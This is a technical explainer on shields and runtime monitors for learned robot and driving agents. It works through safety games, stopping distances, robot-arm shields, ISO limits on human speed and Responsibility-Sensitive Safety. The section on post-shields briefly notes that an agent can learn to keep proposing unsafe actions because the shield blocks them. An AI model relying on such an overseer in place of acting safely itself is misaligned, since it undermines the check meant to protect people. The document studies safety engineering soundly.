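# Shielding and runtime verification of learned agents when the model of people is approximate

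## What shields and runtime monitors do, and what their guarantees say

Shielding and runtime verification are methods for holding a computer-controlled system to written rules while it operates. Both come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines mathematically. Engineers now apply them to systems that learned their behaviour in training, because such systems are usually too complicated to prove safe directly. A shield blocks actions that could lead to a breach of the rules. A runtime monitor checks behaviour against the rules as it happens and reports the result.

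A hospital delivery robot, for example, has to cross a corridor that a person may enter at any moment. The robot is a learned agent, so its policy, the rule by which it chooses between waiting and going, came from training and was not written by a programmer in a form that people could read and check. The hospital has a much simpler requirement, that the robot must never be in the corridor while somebody stands on its track. Stated precisely enough for a program to evaluate, this requirement is a specification, which sorts every possible sequence of events into allowed and forbidden. The shield uses a formal model of the corridor to block or replace "go" when the model shows that going could lead to a violation. The monitor reads the trace, the growing record of what the robot and the person did, and reports whether the specification is satisfied, violated or still undecided.

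Agents of this kind usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and adjust their policy to collect more of a numerical reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a survey in *Communications of the ACM*, explains why this doesn't ensure safety. The agent has to try actions, including harmful ones, to find out what they do, and even a fully trained agent may choose a harmful one. Penalties discourage unsafe actions, but a shield rules them out, within the limits of its model, both during training and in use.

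### The model: probabilities or an opponent

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a function P that gives, for each state s and action a, the probability P(s, a)(s′) of moving to each next state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the corridor, a state records where the robot is and how far away the person is, and P includes the chance that the person steps closer. That chance is the human model, the shield's assumption about what people nearby may do.

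Often nobody knows how likely a person is to make each move. The designer can then drop the probabilities and treat the situation as a two-player game, in which the robot picks an action and an opponent who wants a collision picks the person's move from a list of possible moves. The opponent is a worst-case assumption, not a description of how hospital visitors behave. If the robot can avoid a collision with this opponent, it can avoid one with anybody whose moves are on the list.

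*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) describes such a game for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing in the driving simulator CARLA. The game's only assumption about pedestrians is a speed limit of 2 m/s, which lets them move 1 metre in any direction in each half-second step. A state is unsafe when the car is going faster than 2 m/s within 5 metres of a pedestrian who is closer to the crosswalk than the car is. Because sensor data arrives late, the shield must also allow for every place the pedestrian could have reached since the last reading, so longer delays make it brake the car earlier.

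### Computing a shield on a small grid

The corridor game is small enough to solve by hand. The robot starts in a bay, crosses three corridor cells numbered 1 to 3, and ends on the far side. The person's position is their distance from the robot's track, which ranges from 0 (standing on it) to 4 (at the corridor's only door). An empty corridor counts as distance 4, because someone could be in the doorway. In each step, the robot either waits or moves forward one cell. The person then moves one cell closer, moves one cell away, or stays put.

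The computation starts from the unsafe states, in which the robot is in cell 1, 2 or 3 and the person is at distance 0, and works backwards. Round 1 adds every state in which the person can force an unsafe state whatever the robot does. With the robot in cell 1 or 2 and the person at distance 1, the robot is still in the corridor when the person steps onto the track, whether it waits or goes, so both states join the set. With the robot in cell 3 and the person at distance 1, going takes the robot out in time, so that state is not added. Round 2 repeats the test against the enlarged set and adds one state, with the robot in cell 1 and the person at distance 2. From there, going can lead to cell 2 with distance 1, and waiting can lead to cell 1 with distance 1, both of which are already in the set. Round 3 adds nothing, so the computation stops. The shield permits only actions after which no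 move by the person can lead into the set.

| Robot's position | Distance 0 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay | wait | wait | wait | wait | wait or go |
| Cell 1 | unsafe | added in round 1 | added in round 2 | go | wait or go |
| Cell 2 | unsafe | added in round 1 | go | wait or go | wait or go |
| Cell 3 | unsafe | go | wait or go | wait or go | wait or go |

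The robot may set off only when the person is still at the door. The table also shows that stopping is not always safe. In cell 1 with the person at distance 3, a robot that waits may be trapped one step later, so the shield forces it to keep going.

Geeraerts, Goossens and Stainer (2014), in *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games*, give the general rule. They treat the two players' turns as separate states and start from A₀, the set of bad states. Each round forms Aᵢ₊₁ from Aᵢ by adding

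- every state where the opponent moves and at least one move leads into Aᵢ;
- every state where the agent moves and all moves lead into Aᵢ.

Aᵢ is the set of states from which the opponent can force a bad state within i moves. In a finite game these sets eventually stop growing, and the states left over form the winning region, where the agent can stay safe for ever whatever the opponent does. Computer scientists call this kind of game a safety game. By a theorem in *Games on Graphs* (2024), each state of such a game is winning for exactly one player. The opponent can therefore win from every state outside the winning region, so the shield is never stricter than its model requires.

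The agent's safe choices depend only on the current state, so a finished shield can be a lookup table. Könighofer and colleagues note that computing the shield takes time proportional to the size of the game graph. Graphs grow quickly, though, because each added person or sensor reading multiplies the number of states. Designers keep them manageable by leaving out details that don't affect safety, such as the robot's destination. The survey reports shields for environments with billions of states but says that real applications may need far more.

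### Where the shield sits

A designer can place the shield before or after the agent's decision. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, which suits learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the chosen action with a safe one only if it is unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) points out that a post-shield works even on an agent that has finished training, and that the agent needs no information about the shield. In the paper, the agent can also submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

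Removing a post-shield after training would be a mistake. If the agent receives the reward for the action the shield substitutes, it can learn to keep proposing the unsafe action, since the shield blocks it before it does any harm. Punishing the agent for each unsafe proposal helps, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that the final policy may still propose unsafe actions.

### Absolute and probabilistic guarantees

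The shield in the table gives an absolute guarantee. As long as the person keeps to the listed moves, a violation cannot happen, however unlucky the timing. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that this can ask too much. A drone, in their example, may be unable to exclude a collision with other aircraft that behave very irregularly. A probabilistic shield instead permits an action when its risk stays under a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

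risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a)(s′) · m(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and m(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from s′ in the steps that remain. If no action meets the threshold, their shield falls back on the least risky ones.

Suppose the person in the corridor moves closer with probability 0.2 at each time step and otherwise stands still. The robot is in its bay and the person is at distance 3. The absolute shield makes the robot wait. In the probabilistic model, a violation requires the person to move closer three times in a row while the robot crosses, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. A shield with a threshold of 1% therefore lets the robot go. At distance 2, moving closer in two of the three time steps is enough for a violation, so the risk rises to 0.104 and the same shield makes the robot wait.

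The threshold does not limit the agent's total risk. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a small MDP whose specification allows at most a 10% chance of a violation in four steps. Any policy that takes a certain risky action at most once meets the specification. The shield permits that action at every step, because the agent could still behave perfectly from then on. An agent that takes it every time therefore exceeds the 10% limit. The corridor robot's risk also accumulates over a working day. If it starts 100 independent crossings at a risk of 0.008 each, the chance of at least one violation is about 55%.

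### Formulas and monitors

Specifications need a language, and the usual one is linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". G means "always", F means "eventually", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". Two formulas for the corridor are:

- G ¬(robot in corridor ∧ person on track): at every moment, it is not the case that the robot is in the corridor and a person is on the track.
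- F (robot on far side): at some moment the robot reaches the far side.

A monitor evaluates such a formula on the trace recorded so far. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines a monitor as a function from finite traces to three verdicts: true if every continuation satisfies the formula, false if every continuation violates it, and undecided otherwise. The monitor reports a violation of the first formula at the first step where the robot and the person are both in the wrong place, and it reports success for the second when the robot arrives.

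The first formula is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A violation occurs at a definite point in the trace, and nothing afterwards can repair it. The second is a liveness property, which no finite trace can refute, since the robot could still arrive later. Shields mostly enforce safety properties, and a robot can satisfy the first formula by waiting in its bay forever. Könighofer and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to keep the agent out of states where the goal has become impossible, such as when a drone is in mid-flight with an empty battery. Making the agent pursue the goal is harder, because the shield may intervene just before the agent would have done the right thing on its own.

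Monitors and shields also need different information about the person. A monitor needs an accurate record of where the person was to check the first formula. A shield has to act before the violation, so it needs a model of where the person could go next, as does a monitor meant to warn in advance.

### Where the condition came from

The first shields had no people in them. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, wanted to protect reactive systems, meaning hardware and software that must answer each input at once. Their example is a traffic-light controller where a highway meets a farm road. Three rules matter:

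- both roads never have green at the same time;
- both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches;
- green never passes from one road to the other without a moment of red for both.

Timers, sensors and traffic optimisation may make the controller too complicated to verify, but the shield only has to enforce the three rules. Earlier enforcement methods halted a program that broke a rule, or delayed its actions until they were known to be harmless. Neither works for a traffic light, so Bloem and colleagues required the shield to correct a wrong output immediately and change as little as possible.

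That shield needs no model of the traffic because the rules concern the lights, which the shield controls, and the game allows the input signal to do anything. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the method to reinforcement learning, where the rules concern the outside world. One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre a second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. From these figures, their algorithm calculates that the agent must not open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The guarantee holds only if the figures are right. If the real inflow reached 3 litres a second, a shield working as designed would still let the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and with no outflow the tank would have to hold 102 litres three seconds later.

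Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require the model to be conservative, meaning that it must allow every sequence of events the real environment can produce. For shields near people, this condition is containment. When they build the safety game, they count a state as won for the agent if the specification still holds or if the environment has already done something the model excludes. They call the second kind a "paradise state" because the agent has won there whatever happens next. Their proof establishes that a violation can occur only after the model has turned out to be wrong. They consider the need for an approximate model the method's main downside, and they think it is unavoidable wherever the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

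### If the model holds, the specification holds

All these guarantees are conditionals of the form "if the model holds, the specification holds." A probabilistic shield guarantees a bound on risk instead, but that bound still depends on the model. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) write the conditional as a single formula, assumptions → guarantees, in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. Such a formula is true whenever its assumptions are false, so an accident that follows a broken assumption does not contradict the theorem.

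Georgescu and colleagues use the example of a mine pump. The pump must run when the water is high and must stay off when there is methane, because running it then could set off an explosion. No controller can obey both rules if high water and methane occur together, so the specification assumes that they never do. With that assumption the shield is easy to compute, but its behaviour is undefined if the assumption fails. Georgescu and colleagues observe that existing methods generally treat the model as "fixed and assumed correct".

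In their survey of the field, Könighofer and colleagues write that "the shield's correctness depends on the model being correct", and add that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) warns that an agent that sees only part of its surroundings may violate the specification if the model's graph of possible transitions differs from the real one. If a shield is built from estimated probabilities, as in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its guarantee also requires the estimates to be as accurate as the method claims.

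Models can be inaccurate even in a simulator. Cano Córdoba and colleagues overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking power for safety, but in the pedestrian tests rounding errors occasionally put the game in a state for which the shield had no safe action. No violation followed, but the theorem's guarantee did not apply in those states. Pranger and Könighofer's software removes much of the programming work of shielding, but they still call building faithful models a formidable challenge.

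In the hospital corridor, one running visitor can break the shield's guarantee. The person starts at the door, at distance 4, and the shield correctly lets the robot go. The person then runs, covering two cells in a step where the model allows one. This leaves the robot in cell 1 and the person at distance 2, which is outside the winning region. After another such step, the person is on the track while the robot is still in the corridor. The designer could add running to the list of moves and recompute the shield, but in a corridor this short, the new shield would never let the robot leave its bay.

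Approaches to shielding near people differ in how they handle the guarantee's assumptions about human behaviour. A designer can account for every move a human body could make, assume that people take reasonable care, estimate their behaviour from data and bound the error, or check during operation whether the person's behaviour still fits the model.

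## Allowing for everything a person could physically do

A designer who wants a guarantee without guessing at people's intentions can rely on the physical limits on how people move. A visitor in the hospital corridor may stop, turn back or step onto the robot's track while reading a message, and no model can reliably tell which. But a visitor who is 3 metres from the track now will not be on it a tenth of a second later, whatever they decide. If the shield keeps the robot clear of every place the visitor could reach in time, it needs only their present position and a limit on their speed, with no prediction of where they will go.

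The main argument for this worst-case position is that it assumes little about how people behave. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, observe that many formal methods assume perfect models of the robot and its environment, which does not hold in practice. A worst-case shield does not need a perfect model of the person. The same speed limit covers someone who is distracted and someone who steps in front of the robot to see what it will do. The designer does not need to collect behavioural data, and the guarantee does not weaken when people change their habits after a few months alongside the robot.

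### The containment argument

Let H be the set of behaviours that the human model allows, where a behaviour is a complete account of how a person moves, including how they respond to the robot. The shield is sound for H if the specification holds against every behaviour in H. Let h be the real person's behaviour.

Claim: if the shield is sound for H and h belongs to H, the specification holds with the real person present.

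Proof: soundness covers every member of H, and h is a member.

The proof also shows that if the designer adds behaviours to H and recomputes the shield, the new shield protects everyone the old one protected, because the larger set still includes their behaviour. However, a shield permits an action only if it is safe against every behaviour in the set, so adding behaviours can remove permitted actions but never add any. In the extreme case no useful action remains, as with the corridor robot that could never leave its bay once running was included in the set.

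If h lies outside H, the guarantee does not apply to this person. A single missing behaviour is enough to void it, however accurate the rest of the model is.

A coarse model is therefore harmless if it over-approximates people, meaning that it allows everything they do and also some things they cannot do, such as reversing direction instantly at full speed. Such a model describes human movement poorly but is a good basis for a proof. A model that omits something people do is dangerous, even if it is detailed. A simulation of walking with realistic joints and reaction times may look far more lifelike and still be the wrong basis for a shield because it contains no stumbles.

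Many human models allow some motions that people can't make and exclude others that they can. The pedestrian model of Cano Córdoba and colleagues lets people set off in any direction at any moment, which real people can't do, but limits them to 2 m/s, slower than a running child. Extra detail improves such a model safely only if it removes motions that nobody can make.

### How much space a stop needs

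Suppose a robot is driving at 1 m/s towards a person who is walking towards it. The robot needs 0.1 s to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². It travels 0.1 m while reacting and 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 m while braking, so it covers 0.35 m in 0.6 s before it stands still. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.96 m in the same time. The robot must therefore begin its reaction while the gap is at least 0.35 + 0.96 = 1.31 m. In general,

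gap = v·t + v²/(2b) + u·(t + v/b),

where v is the robot's speed, t its reaction time, b its braking deceleration and u the person's top speed.

If the person runs at 3 m/s, they cover 1.8 m in those 0.6 s, and the robot needs a gap of 2.15 m to stop in time. A shield that assumes 1.6 m/s triggers the stop only when the gap is 1.31 m. The robot and the runner then collide after about 0.34 s, with the robot still moving at about 0.5 m/s, even though nothing in the shield has malfunctioned.

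| Person's top speed | Gap for a robot at 1 m/s | Gap for a robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s | 1.31 m | 0.67 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.55 m | 0.81 m |
| 3 m/s | 2.15 m | 1.16 m |
| 10 m/s (a sprint) | 6.35 m | 3.61 m |

Slowing the robot greatly reduces the room it needs because the person has less time to move. At 0.5 m/s, the robot needs less room to be safe around a runner than it needs around a walker at 1 m/s.

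Imperfect sensors increase the gap. If the robot knows the person's position only to within 5 cm and receives it 0.05 s late, the person could be 0.05 + 1.6 × 0.05 = 0.13 m closer than measured. The shield has to add this distance to every figure in the first row.

### A shield that always has a stop ready

Robot arms make the problem harder, because any part of the arm can hit any part of a person. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, designed a shield for an arm with six joints on a table where a person is working. The learned agent chooses a new target position for the joints every 0.2 s. The shield runs much faster and makes a check every 4 milliseconds:

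1. It takes the next 4 milliseconds of movement towards the agent's target and adds a braking movement along the same path, which ends with the arm at a standstill. This braking movement is the backup action.
2. It computes the person's reachable set for the whole period until the arm would be at rest, assuming that no joint of the body moves faster than 2 m/s.
3. It encloses the arm's movement and the person's reachable space in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. A computer can test very quickly whether two capsules overlap.
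4. If no capsule of the arm overlaps a capsule of the person before the standstill, the arm makes the next 4 milliseconds of its intended movement. If any do, the arm carries out the braking movement from the last successful check.

The safety proof works by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and takes a step only if a verified braking movement follows that step. If the next check fails, the arm uses the braking movement it already has. That movement is still safe even though the person has moved since the shield verified it, because the earlier check allowed for every place the person could reach before the arm stopped. Once the arm is at rest, it is back in its starting condition and the same argument applies.

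This proof does not depend on the agent's policy, so the shield protects people from an untrained agent as well as a trained one. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, describes the same advantage in safety filters based on control theory, whose guarantees hold "under explicit modeling assumptions" whatever the policy.

Hard braking keeps the person's reachable set small. Thumm and Althoff let the robot's joints accelerate at no more than 2 rad/s² in normal movement but brake at up to 10 rad/s². A joint turning at its top speed of 2 rad/s then needs a little over 0.2 s to stop, and in that time a person moving at the assumed speed limit covers about 0.45 m.

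An arm at a standstill counts as safe even if someone then walks into it, which Thumm and Althoff call a "safe collision". In the hospital corridor, however, a stationary robot could still violate the specification. The more lenient definition used for the arm ensures that it always has a backup action. But it also means the guarantee doesn't cover injuries that people cause by their own movement, even if they run into a stationary arm that is holding a blade.

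### What the arm experiments tested

Thumm and Althoff evaluated the shield in simulation by comparing an agent with it to an otherwise identical agent without it. They replayed a motion-capture recording of a person who walks up to the table and works with a wrench, varying the person's position by up to 0.2 m in each direction and the start time by up to a second. Each training run lasted 6,000 episodes.

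In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random target positions. The unshielded agent had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes and the shielded agent had none. Both reached the target in about 65% of episodes by the end of training, although the unshielded agent learned slightly faster. About 10% of the shielded agent's episodes ended in a safe collision, in which the recorded person walked into the stopped arm, and about 25% ran out of time. In most of the failures Thumm and Althoff inspected, the person was blocking the way to the target.

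In the second experiment, the shortest path to the target led through the person. The unshielded agent collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter during the second half. It never learned to reach the target reliably. The shielded agent had no dangerous collisions and learned to move around the person. Collisions end an episode, so preventing them also gave the agent more experience to learn from.

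These results show that the software correctly implemented what the proof requires and that an agent can learn under such a shield, but they are weak evidence about the human model. Both experiments used one recording of somebody doing calm work, and a recorded person cannot be startled by the robot arm or lunge to catch a falling part. If the recorded person stayed below 2 m/s, the theorem already ruled out dangerous collisions.

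### Allowing gentle contact

In some jobs, the person and the arm work so close together that an arm required to stop before any contact would hardly move. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) therefore extends the method to allow contact too weak to injure. The system, SARA shield, uses the same braking movements and reachable sets. If the arm could touch a person, the shield checks that the arm's kinetic energy at that point is below a limit that depends on the body part and the shape of the tool.

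The limit depends on whether the arm could trap the body part, because a hand pressed against the table cannot give way when something hits it. SARA shield treats trapping as possible if the hand's reachable space touches both the arm and a fixed surface. It rules out trapping if the space between arm and surface is wider than the hand, or if the arm is moving away from the surface. It also checks whether two parts of the arm could pinch somebody between them.

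For a tool with a sharp edge, the energy limit at the hand is 0.375 joules if the hand is free and 0.02 joules if the robot arm could trap it. In one of the tests, the arm's effective mass at the point of contact was about 4.3 kg, so these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.42 m/s and 0.10 m/s. The arm can usually keep moving because most possible contacts are harmless and don't trap the person. In simulations with 30 recorded work sessions, it covered 92.6% of its unshielded path, compared with 59.2% for the method that stops before contact.

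Thumm and colleagues tested the contact limits on a real arm. They first had it press on a force sensor that imitates the stiffness of different body parts, with four tool shapes, five body parts and five measurements for each combination. No measurement exceeded its limit. They then had the arm strike a pendulum weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kg, and the energy the pendulum received also stayed below the set limits. These tests are better than a simulation because they check the physical assumptions about the arm. However, the experimenters set the input for the person's position by hand.

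SARA shield both over-approximates and omits. Exact reachable sets generally can't be computed, so the shield computes larger ones, which the containment argument permits. But its figures for the thickness of body parts come from the 95th percentile of a German standard, so a thicker hand or arm could get trapped in a space that the shield considers too wide to trap it. Thumm and colleagues assume that somebody will tell the system when a particularly large person is working beside it.

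More recent work has concentrated on the robot's side of the calculation. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) describes a method from 2025 that computes reachable sets for an arm whose own dynamics are uncertain. *LARC* (2026) certifies that every link of an arm keeps its distance from obstacles throughout a planned movement, including between the points that a simpler program would sample. It first tests the whole movement, then splits it into shorter intervals if the result is inconclusive, and refuses the certificate if the shortest intervals are still inconclusive. LARC assumes static obstacles, so it has no human model. Better calculations of this kind let an arm work closer to things without extra risk, but they cannot correct for people who move faster than the assumed speed limit.

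### The ISO rules and their speed limits

The speed limits in these shields come from industrial safety standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots, and ISO 13855, which covers the distance between a machine and the safeguard that stops it, such as a light curtain.

The current edition of ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) incorporates most of an earlier, separate document on robots that work alongside people. It provides for two methods that correspond to the two arm shields. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stop before a person can reach it. Under power and force limiting, contact may occur but must stay within limits. Anyone who claims to follow the standard must calculate the separation distance by the rules in one of its annexes.

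The more general rules on distance are in ISO 13855, which ISO (2024) revised shortly before. Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855* gives the new formula as

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z.

S is the separation distance, K the person's approach speed and T the whole system's response time. DDS allows for how far a person can reach past the safeguard, and Z covers supplementary distances. In the stopping example, K × T is the 0.96 m that the walker covers. The revised calculation must also include how far the danger point moves relative to the person after the safeguard has reacted, which in the example is the 0.35 m that the robot travels. The new edition also covers distances that change during operation, whether or not the person's direction of approach is known.

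A simple way to follow the separation rule is to stop the arm whenever someone comes within a fixed distance of its base. Thumm and colleagues calculated this distance as 1.17 m for their arm. A reachability shield instead uses the actual speed of the arm and position of the person, so the arm can keep working when someone is about 0.2 m away.

Both arm shields take their limit on human speed from the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, but Thumm and Althoff use 2 m/s and Thumm and colleagues use 1.6 m/s. The higher limit is probably for a reaching arm and the lower one for a walking person. The 2010 edition still matters because ISO 10218-2 cites it by date, and under ISO's rules only the cited edition of a dated reference applies.

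Following the standard does not prove that a robot is safe. The final draft of ISO 10218-2 included a mode in which any contact counts as safe while the robot moves slower than 0.25 m/s. Thumm and colleagues reject this rule as a guarantee, because at that speed a heavy robot can exceed the force limits, and even a light one carrying a sharp tool can injure someone.

### Falls, runs and tools in the hand

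A speed of 1.6 m/s is a brisk walk, and people near robots sometimes move faster. A body part in free fall exceeds 1.6 m/s after dropping 13 cm, and somebody who trips may throw out an arm faster than any limit in these standards. A worker holding a half-metre rod occupies space outside a capsule drawn around the hand, and if the wrist turns at 4 radians per second, the tip of the rod moves at 2 m/s relative to the hand. The model of people omits all of these cases, so the guarantee does not hold while any of them lasts.

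Defenders of the worst-case position can answer that designers already know the remedy, which is to raise the assumed limit on human speed, add the length of the longest permitted tool to the capsules, and recompute. This requires no new theory of human behaviour, and anyone can inspect the resulting assumption because it consists of a few numbers. However, the robot then needs more space around it. With the gap that the table gives for a sprinter, it would stand still in most rooms with people in them.

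The reply is sound, though existing shields apply it only partly. They allow for the worst possible direction and timing, but they assume an agreed maximum speed that ordinary people exceed when they run. Their guarantee therefore covers only people who stay within that limit, and how often people near robots do so has to be measured.

Employers can make the limit more realistic by controlling who enters the area. ISO 10218-2 is written for workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and where the people near the robot are working adults. A factory can train them not to run and mark out where they may carry long tools. The standard excludes healthcare, service robots that the public can approach, and the movement of robots on mobile platforms. The hospital delivery robot is therefore outside its scope, and the corridor has untrained visitors and children in it.

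Shields that permit contact also depend on how people behave. Thumm and colleagues assume, as most work on force limits does, that a person does not actively move into a painful contact. Suppose the sharp-edged tool from their tests approaches a free hand at the permitted 0.42 m/s while the hand moves towards it at 1.6 m/s. They meet at nearly five times the speed the shield allowed for, and the energy of the impact grows with the square of that speed. The hand has stayed within its speed limit, so a bound on human speed cannot rule this accident out, and the guarantee also depends on the worker taking some care.

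## Assuming that people take reasonable care

A shield that permits gentle contact already relies on the worker not to push a hand into the moving tool. Some designers base the whole guarantee on this kind of reliance. They argue that people nearly always try to avoid accidents, and that a robot designed without this assumption has to keep farther from people than a shared space allows.

In the hospital corridor example, the robot stayed in its bay when the designer allowed for running visitors. Suppose the designer instead assumes that visitors may walk, run or turn back, but won't step onto the track while the robot is in the corridor. The robot can then set off whenever the track is clear, even if somebody is one cell away. This assumption doesn't limit speed, so runners no longer violate it, but a visitor who walks onto the track without noticing the robot now violates it.

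### Why a worst-case driver makes traffic impossible

The argument for assuming reasonable care is strongest for road traffic. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car on a highway, surrounded by other cars. Any of them could swerve into it, and nothing it does can rule that out. A shield that guarded against such swerves would have to keep the car out of this position, which according to the paper amounts to "staying in the parking lot".

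Mobileye, the driving-technology company where the three worked, gives the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides. A child on a fast electric bike could suddenly ride out from between them. A car would have to crawl to always be able to brake in time, which would hold up everyone behind it, and no human driver goes that slowly. The company concludes that societies accept some "reasonable risk" so that traffic can move, and that regulators should define how much.

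One alternative is to count accidents instead of proving safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the fatality rate of human driving at about one per million hours. Showing that a self-driving car is a thousand times safer would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and a change to the planning software could mean starting again. They also don't trust simulation to replace this driving, because a simulator that predicts accidents correctly for one policy may miss them for the next. The new policy may do something odd that confuses human drivers in a way nobody programmed into the simulator.

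They therefore want a proof, and take its assumptions about other drivers from the law. Under the duty of care in tort law, the law of compensation for harm, people must take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is their mathematical version of one interpretation of this duty. It has five rules:

- do not hit someone from behind;
- do not cut in recklessly;
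- right of way is given, not taken;
- be careful where visibility is limited;
- avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

A car that follows the rules can still be in an accident. The claim is that it will never cause one.

### The following distance

The first rule becomes a formula for the gap a car must keep from the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a gap safe if the rear car can still stop in time when the front car brakes as hard as the model allows and the rear car makes the worst permitted use of its response time. The smallest such gap is

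d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2m),

or zero if the result is negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| w | speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | response time of the rear car | 1 s |
| a | hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b | gentlest braking of the rear car after the response time | 4 m/s² |
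| m | hardest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

With the example values, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 m before it starts to brake, by which time it is going 22 m/s. Braking takes another 22²/8 = 60.5 m. The front car travels 20²/16 = 25 m before it stops. The required gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

Only m describes the other driver, and the rear car cannot measure it. If the designer assumes that the front car may brake at 10 m/s², its stopping distance shrinks to 20 m and the required gap grows to 61.5 m.

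| Hardest braking assumed of the front car | Required gap |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| no limit | 81.5 m |

In the last row, the rear car treats the moving car ahead as if it were stationary. With cars 4.5 m long, a lane at 20 m/s carries about 1,180 cars an hour at a gap of 56.5 m and about 840 at 81.5 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that such defensive driving does not allow a normal flow of traffic. They want regulation to set the values because they determine what drivers may expect of one another.

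Suppose the rear car stays 56.5 m behind the front car, which then brakes at 10 m/s², harder than the formula assumes. If the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits the stationary front car at about 6.3 m/s. If it holds its speed during the response time instead, it stops 6.5 m short. When an assumption is broken, the proof no longer holds, but a crash is not certain because the formula also allows for poor driving by the rear car.

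The rear car's own parameters matter at least as much. Cutting its response time to 0.2 s, which is plausible for a computer, reduces the required gap from 56.5 m to about 31 m. On ice, the car's guaranteed minimum braking is far lower, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different values for different road surfaces.

### What the proof covers

To keep people safe, a formula for a safe gap needs a rule for what to do when the gap becomes too small. In RSS, this rule is called the "proper response". For the first ρ seconds after the gap becomes too small, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it may not move off until the gap is safe.

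The proof works by induction, like the one for the robot arm with a verified stop. The car starts at a safe gap. A collision can happen only after the gap first becomes too small, and from that moment the proper response stops the car in time. The car is then at rest or back at a safe gap, and the argument repeats. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study, checked this part of RSS by machine. It used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine program decisions with continuous motion, to prove that collisions do not occur along the direction of travel.

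In heavy traffic, the rules let a car deal with each of its neighbours separately. For each one, the car computes the highest acceleration the rules allow, and it then stays within the lowest of these limits. This works only because the rules never require a car to speed up. If a car had to accelerate whenever somebody approached fast from behind, that could conflict with having to brake for the car in front.

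When one car follows another, the proof assumes very little of the driver in front, only that they do not brake harder than m or reverse. For oncoming traffic, the safe gap is the distance in which both cars can stop if both drivers respond properly, and the driver on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder. With the example values and 4 m/s² of braking for each, two cars approaching each other at 20 m/s need 163 m. If the other driver never brakes, no gap is large enough to ensure that a stopped car won't be hit.

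The rules apply to every vehicle, but an operator controls only its own, as *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) points out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no accidents if everybody obeyed the rules, a result they call "utopia". On real roads, the theorem guarantees only that the car does not cause a collision. Even that requires the car to detect what is around it. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that a car whose sensors miss the vehicle ahead cannot be sure of obeying the first rule.

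### RSS in standards and industry

The idea that a safety model should state its assumptions about other drivers is now part of a standard. In April 2022 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 2846, which defines a minimum set of reasonable assumptions that developers of automated driving systems must consider in their safety models (IEEE, 2022). A Mobileye vice-president chaired the early work, according to the company's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety Gains Traction Worldwide*. The standard applies to safety models in general, so developers can follow it without using RSS.

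The work has continued without Mobileye in a leading role. A guide to applying the assumptions, IEEE 3321, appeared in April 2025 (IEEE). A status report (IEEE, 2026) announces an amendment that adds more scenarios and types of road user. Eight companies had votes in the working group in May 2026, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora, but not Mobileye.

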